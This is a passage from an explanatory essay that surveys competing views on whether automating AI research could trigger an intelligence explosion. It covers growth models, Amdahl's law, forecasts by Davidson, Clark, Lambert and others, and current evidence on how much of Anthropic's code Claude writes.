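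With all four parameters at their medians, software progress starts at eight times its recent pace, climbs to about nine times in the third month and then slows, because r has fallen below 1. The first year brings about 26 doublings of software, or slightly more than three years of overall progress. There would have been 32 doublings if the pace had stayed at eight times. Nearly all the extra speed in the median case therefore comes from the jump at full automation rather than from the loop accelerating afterwards. Ten years of progress in one year usually requires a loop that does accelerate, with a high r and distant limits.

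These estimates are modest compared with older ones. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom found it plausible that AI could go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks. Davidson and Houlden think that progress over a year could easily average three times its recent pace and might average ten times, but that 30 times would require a completely new approach to AI. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers.

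The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached a faster timetable by a different method. The forecast published with its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* has four main milestones. A *superhuman coder* matches the best human programmers but may lag in research taste, the judgment of which experiments are worth running. A *superhuman AI researcher* matches the best human researcher at every part of the job. The gap between a *superintelligent AI researcher* and the best human researcher is twice the gap between the best human researcher and a typical one. The last is superintelligence in every kind of intellectual work.

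To date these milestones, the forecasters relied less on r and more on how long people would need to reach each one without AI. They then adjusted for AI's help, estimating that the superhuman coder makes research about five times as fast and the superhuman AI researcher about 417 times as fast. A step that would take people ten years would take two years with the superhuman coder and about nine days with the superhuman AI researcher. Their median forecast was eight months from the superhuman coder to the superintelligent AI researcher, and five more to general superintelligence. Davidson and Houlden translate this, very roughly, into ten years of progress in 13 months, and their own model gives about a 20 per cent chance of faster progress. The forecasters' method avoids the difficulty of measuring r, but it depends on an estimate of how long people would take to build systems that don't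 yet exist.

### When the loop might close

All these calculations start from the day AI can do the whole job. In *Automating AI Research*, an essay published in May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) gives a probability of at least 60 per cent that an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. He doesn't expect this in 2026, but he thinks somebody may demonstrate it within a year or two with a model well short of the frontier, where training is cheaper and fewer people work on each system.

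Clark's case rests on the view that AI research rarely depends on a brilliant idea such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers, he says, mostly take a system that works, make some part of it bigger, see what breaks and fix it. They also run many variations on old experiments. Clark doubted in May that AI could yet invent radical new ideas, but he thinks a system that did the routine work well could still keep improving itself, though more slowly than a creative one.

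Clark relies on public tests of the separate skills involved, and on the trend across all of them rather than any one score. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up the code that trains a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026, while a person would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. In another test, PostTrainBench, agents have to turn small raw models into useful ones. In April 2026 the best agents scored 25 to 28 per cent, against 51 per cent for versions made by professional teams. Clark concludes that AI can already automate much of AI engineering and perhaps all of it, but he is less sure about research. A forecast for 2028 therefore depends on research judgment improving as engineering skill has, and the tests he cites provide less evidence about that.

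Clark's forecast covers who will do the work but not how fast it will go. A paper published in September 2026, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, addresses both. Its 22 authors include Clark, the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. The paper reports that some experts expect full automation of AI research within the next few years. Only a few thousand people now work on frontier AI research, and the paper argues that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. As these automated researchers helped to build better successors, the workforce would grow again, and years of progress might take months or less.

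The paper's most striking projection is based on r, the return to research. According to the Chinese-language report *The First RSI Paper by "AI Godfather" Hinton* (Dong, 2026), the paper cites studies of three areas of AI research whose central estimates of r lie between about 1.2 and 1.9. If AI research became fully automated and similar returns continued, AI could advance ten times as fast after about a year and a half, so progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

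Both conditions matter, and the paper doesn't claim that either is certain to hold. The Greek outlet InfoCom (2026) reports in *Researchers seek state control before a possible "intelligence explosion"* that its authors acknowledge that hardware limits, the difficulty of automating everything and diminishing returns to research could slow or prevent an explosion. They signed in a personal capacity, so the paper doesn't commit their employers. Their names show that people with a close view of the work inside rival laboratories take the possibility seriously, but add nothing to the evidence about r, which comes from the same kind of historical data that Eth and Davidson used.

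### What the view predicts

The central prediction is that years of progress would happen in months, and that progress would keep accelerating even if a laboratory stopped hiring and buying chips. The prediction would be wrong for a laboratory if AI systems did all its research on an unchanged stock of chips and each doubling of efficiency still took longer than the last.

Research would also be organised differently. With millions of AI researchers, the number of human staff would matter little, and computing power would become the main scarce input. Managers would mostly decide how to divide chips between AI researchers, experiments and training runs. Eth and Davidson expect such a laboratory to run smaller experiments and extrapolate the results to full scale, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers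 would watch each experiment and stop it as soon as the answer was clear. Training runs would get shorter, because a model that took months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished. More of the progress might come from prompting, fine-tuning and better tools, which need fewer chips. Eth and Davidson think AI researchers might even stop training models altogether and design systems by hand, because skilled labour would be cheaper than computing power.

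People would no longer be needed for any step of the research. They would do only the work they chose to keep, mainly setting goals and approving results. Davidson and Houlden's figures are for a laboratory that never waits for approval, so a company that insisted on understanding each new model before building the next would progress more slowly than they project. As a reason for such caution, Clark points out that if a method for keeping models safe were 99.9 per cent reliable in each generation, and the errors accumulated, it would be about 95 per cent reliable after 50 generations and about 61 per cent after 500.

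Human reactions might even keep the pace of AI progress steady. Eth and Davidson compare the situation to the COVID pandemic, when governments imposed restrictions as infections rose and lifted them as infections fell. In many countries, this kept the rate of spread close to the level at which infections neither grow nor decline for long periods. If people put up barriers when AI progress seemed too fast and removed them when it seemed too slow, growth could stay roughly exponential even if the technology alone would have made it explosive.

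Governments would need to see the acceleration in order to respond, and tracking chips, the usual method, would not reveal it. Many proposed rules apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but in a software intelligence explosion the same chips would produce much more capable systems every few months. The September paper therefore recommends that companies report the share of their research that is automated, the pace of progress and how they divide their research spending.

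## The view that self-improvement is real but lossy

Nathan Lambert expects AI systems to become central to building their successors, but he doubts that this will lead to runaway progress. He named and defended this position in his March 2026 essay *Lossy self-improvement*. Lambert works on the post-training of openly available language models, and he bases much of his case on the difficulties he encounters in that work. He argues that friction reduces the gain from each round of self-improvement, so progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

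Lambert still forecasts at least a year of rapid progress at the frontier, and socially destabilising effects within a few years. He thinks AI could pass a common test of artificial general intelligence, the ability to stand in for most remote workers. But because models are very good at some things and poor at others, he doesn't think they will look much like replacement employees even then.

Lambert writes that recursive self-improvement can cause an intelligence explosion only if three conditions hold. The loop must be closed, so that models keep producing better models. It must amplify itself, with each new model bringing a bigger improvement than the last. And it must keep running without losing efficiency, or the early exponential growth will flatten into a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve).

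These conditions are stricter than the growth model requires. The 500 researchers in the earlier example never close their loop, yet their progress accelerates as long as E, the total elasticity, is above 1. A loop can also lose something in every round and still speed up if enough is left. Lambert therefore has to show that the losses are large, but he doesn't estimate their size. The technology writer Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that, on the best current data, the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

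### Research with a single number to improve

Lambert's first friction is that the research that AI can automate is too narrow. Agents do well when they have one number to improve. Andrej Karpathy's tool autoresearch, for example, lets them run experiments to reduce a model's test loss, which is its error in predicting text it hasn't seen. Lambert expects such tools to be useful, but he points out that people don't always find a model with a lower loss more helpful. Scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as training runs grow, predict that loss will keep falling, but not whether the improvement will be worth anything to users.

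Reinforcement learning scores are closer to what users want, since the environment a model trains in can also serve as a test. But a model that gets better at many of the tasks it trains on may not get better at designing experiments or building models.

Developers of a leading model also have to make it good at many things at once. Lambert thinks more than 90 per cent of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially because training for one skill can damage others. He therefore gives less weight than Clark does to PostTrainBench, which tests how well agents turn small raw models into useful ones, and he expects progress on it to become distorted very quickly. He considers raising one score a very different skill from making many ideas work together, as the best researchers do.

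Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, connects the narrowness to how companies train models. Many recent gains came from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Those gains don't imply that models are improving at the parts of research that have no such check. He cites an experiment in which agents could do the engineering for unpublished research questions but persisted with approaches that had plainly failed.

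Lambert compares the promise of self-improvement to that of AutoML, a field that used automated search to choose the design and settings of models. AutoML caused great excitement while he was a doctoral student, from 2017 to 2022, but it never changed his job. He thinks language models will achieve more than AutoML did, though not enough to replace top researchers any time soon. The comparison is weaker than his argument about narrow targets, because AutoML searched among options that people had laid out in advance, whereas a coding agent can write new ones. Lambert himself expects agents to move on from writing low-level code to choosing a model's architecture.

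### Optimisation and new paradigms

Lambert considers two stages of automation real. In the first, already under way, AI takes over engineering, so experiments run faster and use chips more fully. In the second, it takes over basic model research, choosing settings and running minor experiments. Lambert sees no obvious route to a third stage, in which a laboratory would have to make good use of thousands of agents at once or get discoveries from them that open a new line of progress.

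Lambert gives two examples of such lines. GPT-4 showed in 2023 what much larger models could do, and by 2025 reasoning models had shown the value of spending more computing power on each answer. He expected the big step in 2026 to come from using AI to polish the whole workflow while training runs kept growing. He calls this kind of progress hill-climbing, in which researchers keep any change that raises a score. He worries that it won't produce the next paradigm, which might be continual learning (models that go on learning after release) or world models (systems that learn how their surroundings behave). Each paradigm follows its own S-curve, and the early part of the curve feels exponential to people working at that stage.

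*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on the obstacles to a sudden takeoff, makes the same distinction between exploiting a paradigm and creating one. Its author expects AI-assisted research to produce some new abstractions in the coming decade, at first through people and agents working together on problems neither could solve alone.

Clark thinks this matters less, because a system that only did routine research well could keep improving itself. The current paradigm might have enough room for a long acceleration before anyone needed another. People could also supply the next paradigm. So even if Lambert is right that optimisation doesn't produce paradigms, that may limit how long an acceleration lasts without preventing it from starting.

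### Amdahl's law

Lambert's second friction is that each extra agent adds less than the one before. He argues that a laboratory with 10,000 AI workers in a data centre could hardly direct them all at one problem, because the models are so alike that they propose similar solutions and because people have to supervise them. One researcher gains a lot from three or four agents working on separate parts of a problem, and some people get more out of 30 or 40. Lambert doubts that many could come up with 300 or 400 tasks for agents every day, and he expects AI managers to run into the same difficulty soon.

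To illustrate the limit he borrows Amdahl's law from computer architecture. The law gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If p is the share of the original time that goes to that part, and s is how many times faster the part becomes, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes 80 days of work in a 100-day project ten times faster, that work takes 8 days. The other 20 days don't change, so the project takes 28 days and is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the automated work took no time, the project would still need 20 days, so it can never be more than 5 times faster.

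Computer architects usually take s to be the number of processors that share the work. If 100 agents divided the 80 days of work perfectly, the project would take 20.8 days. With 10,000 agents it would take just over 20, so the extra 9,900 would save less than a day. Real agents would take longer, because they would duplicate some of one another's work, which the law doesn't account for.

The law also shows how a feedback loop could weaken as it runs. At first, making the automated work 1 per cent faster makes the whole project 0.8 per cent faster. Once that work runs at ten times its original speed, another 1 per cent makes the project only 0.29 per cent faster, and at a hundred times, 0.04 per cent. If better models only ever sped up the same 80 per cent of research, the core feedback loop would weaken with each generation, and E would fall towards the self-feedback of research alone, which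 studies of other industries put well below 1.

The ceiling of 5 holds only under four conditions. First, the 80 per cent must be a share of time, which can differ a lot from a share of tasks. Second, the remaining work and the automated work must not overlap. If researchers can plan one project while agents carry out another, the laboratory finishes more projects a year than the law implies. Third, the remaining work must take as long as before. AI might shorten it by preparing decisions well, or lengthen it by producing more results to read. Fourth, the laboratory must keep working in the same way. One with very cheap experiments might test all ten ideas instead of debating which to try.

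Most importantly, the human share has to stay fixed. The usual reply to Lambert's argument is that it will shrink as models improve.

| Share of the original time that AI speeds up | Speed-up if that part runs 10 times faster | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Under Amdahl's law, the ceiling on speedup doubles each time the share of work that isn't automated halves, and it disappears if everything is automated. If automation advances quickly, which is also the condition that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues set for explosive growth, the ceiling might not matter for long. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, however, argues that even with 95 per cent of a process automated, the other 5 per cent can still limit its speed, whether it consists of taste, creativity or bureaucracy. Amdahl's law can't settle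 this disagreement, because it only converts a claim about what AI can't do into a limit on speed, and that claim needs its own evidence.

### Money, politics and customers

Lambert's third friction is that people decide who gets scarce resources. Research leaders choose which bets a company makes, and every team competes for computing power. The improvements AI had made by March 2026 were mostly local ones that used less than $1 million of resources a day. Lambert finds it unlikely that a company would give AI models billions of dollars' worth of computing power to run experiments from start to finish. In March he thought this friction would never go away but had only a minor effect on the rate of improvement.

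By September, Lambert gave more weight to resource bottlenecks and politics. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) calls them a major factor in building strong models, and one that AI can do much less to speed up. He also doubts that laboratories can keep spending the same share of their growing computing power on internal research, particularly once they go public and investors examine their finances.

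*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* extends this argument from the laboratory to its customers. Companies must eventually justify the cost of frontier training, and the essay stresses that they do so largely by getting people to use the models. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said the company would go bankrupt if it bought $1 trillion of computing power a year in 2027 and its revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold. Customers need time to fit AI into old systems and satisfy regulators, and developers depend on customers to learn where current models are weak.

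AI might find ways around such obstacles. The same essay gives the example of India's pharmaceutical industry, which in the 1990s avoided the research bottlenecks of Western firms by inventing much cheaper ways to make drugs. But reshaping the industry took years of trial, regulatory work and institutional change, and the essay concludes that getting around a bottleneck is slow too.

Slow adoption would limit revenue, and therefore the money for more chips. This matters a great deal if AI progress depends on ever more computing power, but much less for a software intelligence explosion, which needs no new chips. A laboratory in that position would need enough income to keep its existing chips running, but its research wouldn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt AI.

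### The complexity brake and earlier feedback loops

All three frictions reflect a more general idea, the *complexity brake*, which Lambert takes from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Allen claims that the more progress science makes towards understanding intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. As evidence, the passage Lambert quotes cites patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900 and have declined since, and Joseph Tainter's argument in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* that added complexity brings diminishing returns. Lambert sees the same pattern in language models, which get harder to build as they get better.

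Patent counts are weak evidence, because they don't measure how valuable each invention is and total output can rise while output per person falls. The brake itself is less controversial. It corresponds to a positive β in the growth model, and Eth and Davidson assume it even in their example of accelerating progress. The brake prevents acceleration only if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the AI workforce.

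*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay from the GPT-4 period, looks for precedents in other feedback loops. Teachers train the next generation of teachers, yet teaching doesn't get dramatically better each time. Better chips run the software that engineers use to design chips, and evolution improves the mechanisms of evolution, but neither process has run out of control. The same feedback occurs in companies. Suppose a manufacturer with costs of $10 million a year spends $5 million on a process that is 3 per cent more efficient. The $300,000 it saves each year could go towards another round of improvement, but the savings are too small to pay for one, since recovering the original $5 million would take more than 16 years.

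In each case something outside the loop sets a limit: human intelligence for teaching, manufacturing for chips, the size of the market for a company. For AI the limit might be hardware, training data or the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The precedents make it plausible that the AI loop will level off, but they don't indicate when. Chips improved exponentially for decades before progress slowed. The essay allows that AI might be the first such process to escape its limits. It also says that AI could take over little of the work of AI research at the time, and that has since changed.

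*Iron Makes Iron*, which an OpenAI employee wrote in a personal capacity in November 2026, takes a more optimistic lesson from history. Smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. The author calls this *weak recursion*, where a technology is an important input to its own production. In *strong recursion*, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself, which the author believes has never happened. The author expects that even weak recursion in AI could bring faster gains over the next year or so than anyone has yet seen, but its pace is limited by how much capital companies can raise.

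### Which losses might not last

The limit on how many agents one person can direct already looks temporary. Lambert had doubted that many researchers could keep 300 agents busy, but six months later he described OpenAI and Anthropic as running thousands at once. He said an interview with the AI researcher Noam Brown made him appreciate how much this could speed up short-term progress on important problems with measurable results. But he attributes the gain to the growing supply of computing power for running models, and he warns against mistaking it for recursive self-improvement.

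Lambert's second friction, the similarity of the agents, could be harder to overcome. It is a reasonable guess, but nobody has yet established how quickly returns fall as a laboratory adds copies of similar models. Trammell has proposed an experiment to measure this, and Lambert (2026), in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, lists the scaling of multi-agent systems among the questions that researchers have badly neglected.

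Today's models and training methods are limited to narrow targets, but the targets could widen if researchers found ways to score more of what models do. Someone would still have to choose the scores. Lambert wrote in an October 2026 *Interconnects* essay on benchmarks, "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." Whether models can learn that judgment is an empirical question. Lambert gives reasons to doubt that they can, but no evidence that they can't.

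Human understanding changes more slowly. Lambert accepts that designing and testing experiments may soon go ten times faster, but he doesn't expect the same for forming hypotheses and building intuition. Much of science consists of communicating with colleagues and agreeing on standards, and people will get only slightly better at that. But the need for human understanding slows progress only as long as people insist on it, and the same is true of human control over budgets. A company could give up both, and competition might push it to, so these two frictions depend on choices as well as technology.

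People can share most of Lambert's technical views without sharing his forecast. He largely agreed with the researchers John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill when they discussed on a podcast what current methods can do, but their timelines surprised him. According to a summary that Lambert had an AI model make, Schulman expected AI to make AI researchers ten times as productive in about two years, while O'Neill expected this to take five to ten years. O'Neill's reason resembles Lambert's, that people need time to absorb information and decide what to try next.

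Lambert has written that fundamental breakthroughs requiring imagination would change his mind and make him see AI as a less predictable force. For now, he regards it mainly as a tool for sustaining progress as scaling gets exponentially more expensive. He wrote this before METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. In a talk later that month, he returned to recursive self-improvement and discussed which of his own projects would be nearly automatable.

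### What lossy self-improvement predicts

If Lambert is right, a few researchers will direct very large numbers of agents. Progress will be quick wherever a laboratory can measure success, and people will still choose the direction. Excellent researchers will become more valuable, whereas in a software intelligence explosion their numbers would hardly matter. Gains would shrink if spending on chips stopped growing.

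Lambert's prediction of roughly linear progress is harder to check because it depends on the measure. A steady rise of 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be linear, but it would match the effect of multiplying training compute by ten every year, which is exponential growth. Lambert doesn't specify which measure he means.

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* recommends a more useful test, which is to compare the pace of improvement with growth in research spending. METR's finding doesn't settle the matter by itself. *Iron Makes Iron* points out that laboratories have enormously increased the computing power they use to run models, and suggests that people specified most of the tasks on which Anthropic's models improved. One doubling of the pace also fits the large step that Lambert expected in 2026. Repeated doublings without a comparable rise in staff or computing power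 would be very hard to reconcile with his view.

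## The view that automation brings a large but bounded speed-up

A third group expects something like one large acceleration followed by a slowdown, which differs from both Lambert's expectation of roughly linear progress and the prediction of runaway progress. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) describes people who agree that automated researchers would speed up AI progress but think that something would block the explosive feedback loop. The obstacle might be the growing difficulty of finding new algorithms, or a dependence on chips.

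This view doesn't depend on whether people stay involved in the research. A laboratory could automate all its research, have a return to research below 1 and still make several years of progress before it slowed down. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*, a blog post, argues that people usually treat the speed-up and the runaway loop as a single claim, so an argument against the loop seems to refute the speed-up too.

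### A big jump, then a fade

The post summarises a 2026 technical note from the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety. The note sets r, the return to research, to 0.7 and keeps median estimates for everything else. The loop can't sustain itself at that value, but the model still gives 3.5 years of AI progress in the first year after full automation, with no growth in computing power.

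If the stock of chips is fixed, all this progress has to come from software. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied about half of recent progress, so they count three years of overall progress as six years of software progress. By the same convention, 3.5 years of overall progress counts as seven.

The first jump comes from replacing the workforce with far more researchers who also think faster. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a laboratory with as much total computing power as a real one but fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects this laboratory to discover a lot less should expect one with a great many automated researchers to discover a lot more. The comparison supports a jump of some size, but adding researchers may not help as much as removing them hurts. A laboratory with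 too few people might waste its chips, while one that already uses its chips well might gain little from more staff.

Forethought's interview study *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, the source of the earlier estimate of a 2- to 20-fold speed-up, also concludes that computing power for experiments would probably be a bottleneck. AI researchers could still learn more from the same chips, for instance by designing better experiments and choosing better projects.

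An example shows why the jump fades. Suppose a laboratory's software has been doubling every six months, and full automation makes progress eight times as fast, which is Davidson and Houlden's median. Each doubling of efficiency then lets the laboratory run twice as many AI researchers. With their median elasticity of 0.3, twice as many researchers raise the pace by 23 per cent. But at an r of 0.7, each doubling also makes further improvements harder to find, which divides the pace by 1.35. The net effect is that each doubling takes about 9 per cent longer than the last. (Eth and Davidson's example with the same r slowed more sharply because it assumed a pace that responds more strongly both to extra researchers and to harder problems.)

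The laboratory gets about ten doublings in the first year, five in the second and three and a half in the third. In the sixth year it gets fewer than two, which is fewer than it got a year before automation, when it was still hiring people and buying chips.

Ten doublings are five years of software progress at the old rate, or 2.5 years of overall progress. To reach 3.5 years, the first jump in this example would have to be about 14-fold instead of 8-fold. Results of this kind therefore depend on the size of the jump and on how much AI had already sped up research, as well as on r. If AI had already doubled the pace of research just before full automation, an eightfold jump over the human-only pace would be only a fourfold increase over the pace at that point.

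### If the supply of chips keeps growing

Laboratories will probably keep buying chips after they automate their research. In *Speed-up calculator*, Davidson works out what happens if computing power keeps growing at a constant percentage rate and the feedback loop is too weak for progress to keep accelerating on its own. He credits Ryan Greenblatt with the point that automation would still speed up progress in this case.

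Progress speeds up for two reasons in his calculation. The research workforce grows faster than before, because its growth now depends on computing power instead of hiring. Each gain also leads to further gains through a feedback loop. If each per cent of software progress produces another 0.5 per cent by making the AI researchers better, that 0.5 per cent produces another 0.25, and so on, for a total of 2 per cent. The loop multiplies progress by 1/(1 − r), where r here counts only the contribution of AI researchers' thinking. An r of 0.8 gives a multiplier of 5. The multiplier grows without limit as r approaches 1, and above 1 each gain produces a larger one.

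Davidson estimates, using what he calls his quick best guesses, that software progress would become 3.3 times as fast. If growth in computing power, which supplies the other half of AI progress, continues at its old rate, AI progress as a whole would become about 2.1 times as fast.

That is much less than 3.5 years of progress in one year, but Davidson's calculator gives only the lasting change in the growth rate and leaves out the sudden arrival of a larger workforce. Together, the two figures suggest a burst of progress when research becomes fully automated, followed by a steadier pace that is still faster than before. The faster pace would last only while the supply of chips kept growing, as with any feedback loop too weak to sustain itself.

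### Growth spurts

Both calculations assume that AI improves all parts of software evenly. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably help with some parts of model training much more than others, which would produce *growth spurts*.

Suppose developing a model requires two processes, and AI can improve only the second. Efficiency is the inverse of the computation needed, so if the costs of the two processes add up, overall efficiency A is given by

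1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both efficiencies start at 1, each process needs one unit of computation and the total is two. Even if AI cut the second process's computation to zero, the first would still need one unit. Unlimited progress on the second process therefore only doubles overall efficiency, for the same reason that Amdahl's law limits the speed of a project.

| Efficiency of the second process | Total computation | Overall efficiency compared with the start | Overall gain from a further 1% improvement in the second process |
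|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33% |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.98 | 0.01% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The last column shows the loop weakening. At first, improving the second process by 1 per cent makes the whole 0.5 per cent more efficient. After a hundredfold improvement, another 1 per cent adds almost nothing to overall efficiency, so it hardly improves the models that are supposed to make the next discovery.

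The growth condition for this case has an extra term to account for the weakening link between the second process and overall progress. The term is −0.5 when the two processes cost the same, and it approaches −1 as the second becomes very cheap. The core loop depends on the same link, so the loop's contribution falls towards zero. Eventually, the self-feedback of the second process would have to exceed 2 on its own to keep overall progress accelerating, which is far above the estimates for other industries.

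But a spurt can be large before it ends. If the process that AI improves starts with 99 per cent of the computation, overall efficiency can rise up to a hundredfold. For much of that rise the link is still strong, and the loop may pass the test for self-sustaining acceleration. Someone who measured it then and assumed constant elasticities would predict a runaway. The spurt would also restart if AI became able to improve the other process.

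A spurt can also end because an algorithm reaches its natural limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. A kernel that uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Some other algorithms have become orders of magnitude more efficient and might do so again.

They suggest that AI will help most where results are easy to check, such as when a laboratory wants to run a finished model at lower cost or get better answers from it. They expect AI to help less with choosing a new architecture, which is harder to check. This matters for interpreting the tests on which Clark bases his forecast, including one in which a model made code run 52 times faster. Nobody can work out the laboratory's overall gain from that figure without knowing how much of its computing goes into that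 kind of code.

### Faster progress or a different kind of AI

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, assumes that AI research will soon be substantially automated. He describes a scenario in which AI progress becomes much faster but stays within the familiar paradigm, and many people conclude that automated research has fallen short of its promise. He compares this to standing by a road as one sports car passes at 200 miles an hour and another at 300. A bystander may barely notice the difference, even though it is enormous to anyone inside the car.

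In Ball's other scenario, the second car has taught itself to fly, and the people at the wheel can only describe what it did. He means that automated research might change the nature of AI and the way the field develops. He doesn't claim to know which scenario is more likely.

Ball reports that people who expect a bounded speed-up point to diminishing returns. On one reading of the scaling laws, ten times the computing power takes a system from 90 to 99 per cent reliability, and another tenfold increase only takes it to 99.9 per cent. People who expect more reply that researchers can still find plenty of easy improvements in algorithms. Ball cites Dario Amodei's estimate that human-led research already makes each laboratory's computing power about four times as effective every year.

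Ball's scenarios differ in kind as well as speed, which makes them hard to place in a growth model. A laboratory whose efficiency was growing only modestly might make a discovery that changed what AI systems can do, and efficiency could improve very quickly without any such discovery.

AI companies hold most of the evidence that would narrow the range of outcomes. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find that AI systems already automate significant parts of AI research, but they know of no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They consider the effect on the pace of progress unclear because laboratories don't systematically report how much of their research is automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how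 much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories for similar data. Given this uncertainty, Sarma and colleagues look for policies that would work reasonably well on several different paths.

### A forecast for 2029

In August 2025 METR published a pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. One question was whether the growth rate of *effective compute*, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance, while the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predicting events) gave it 8 per cent.

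Tripling the growth rate of effective compute is a demanding test. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect include annual growth of at least fourfold in training compute and about threefold in algorithmic efficiency, so effective compute grows roughly twelvefold. At three times that exponential rate, it would grow about 1,700-fold a year (12 cubed). If training compute still grew fourfold, software progress would have to be about five and a half times as fast as it is now. Davidson's best guess is that a fully automated laboratory would make it 3.3 times as fast, apart from the initial burst. A person could therefore expect full automation to bring a large, lasting speed-up and still answer the METR question with a low probability.

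Part of the forecast period has passed, so the forecast could in principle be partly checked, but little information about the training compute of models released since 2024 is public. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, but that finding is about performance on well-specified tasks and can't be converted directly into growth in effective compute.

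### Too cautious or too optimistic

People who expect runaway self-improvement can accept everything in the bounded view as a description of the next few years. If Clark is right about the timing, people would hold research back only briefly before the loop closes.

This objection works only against the version of the view in which people are the limit. If r stays below 1, closing the loop brings a larger jump, but the jump still fades. A stronger objection is that the limits could move. Cunningham and colleagues think research has probably become more responsive to better models over time. For instance, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also imagine a system that is good only at narrow optimisation but, while pursuing a better benchmark score, discovers an algorithm that learns from very little data and keeps learning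 in use. If several years of progress happened in one, laboratories would have more chances to make such a discovery before the burst ended.

The first jump may be much smaller than the calculations assume. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates that AI had made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of research labour, and better algorithms also depend on computing power for experiments. The essay attributes perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of overall progress to algorithms and the rest to more training compute and data. Automating all research labour would remove only the first of these three limits on the speed-up.

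Full automation could also speed up research less than expected if models still acquired their deeper skills only during training. A researcher who thinks 30 times as fast gains less from that speed if learning something really new requires waiting for the next version of the model. So the size of the jump is an open question even among people who agree about r.

### What the bounded view predicts

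If this view is right, progress should come in bursts and plateaus. When AI becomes able to improve an expensive part of development, efficiency should rise quickly, then slow as the remaining parts come to dominate the cost. A single burst or plateau isn't enough to establish whether a loop has become self-sustaining or has stopped producing gains. Because the view allows for both, it is easy to defend after the fact. A fair test would require naming in advance the process that AI will speed up and its share of the total cost, which limits how large the burst can be.

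Progress should also be uneven across tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. They imagine AI solving long-standing puzzles in mathematics and making breakthroughs in computational chemistry while improving only slowly in messier fields. A laboratory's algorithmic progress could even keep accelerating without a matching acceleration in the economy, if AI improved faster at the skills needed to find algorithms than at those needed for most other work.

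As long as people remain in the loop, their work should shift towards the tasks that AI speeds up least. Researchers would write less code and spend more time choosing questions and checking results, particularly where a check requires an expensive training run or a judgment about whether a model has become more useful. On this view, if AI later took over those tasks too, there would be another burst of progress as soon as people left the loop. Each doubling after that would take longer than the last unless the laboratory kept adding chips.

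## How much of AI research AI systems now do

AI systems now write most of Anthropic's code and can run long series of experiments with little help, but people still set the direction. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which measure their own staff and models and often use a model to grade the results. Outside tests are few and small, but they cover research on open-ended questions with no score to improve, which the companies' figures mostly leave out.

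### Writing code

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. The 80 per cent figure may itself be too low, because the company's records miss some of Claude's contributions and the remaining lines include code that other software generated automatically.

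The percentage of code lines written by AI doesn't measure its share of the work, because people still have to decide what to build, explain it to the agent and check the result. AI also makes code so easy to produce that people ask for things they would never have written themselves. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic says it wouldn't otherwise have been done, so although the fixes were useful, they didn't save the company four years of labor.

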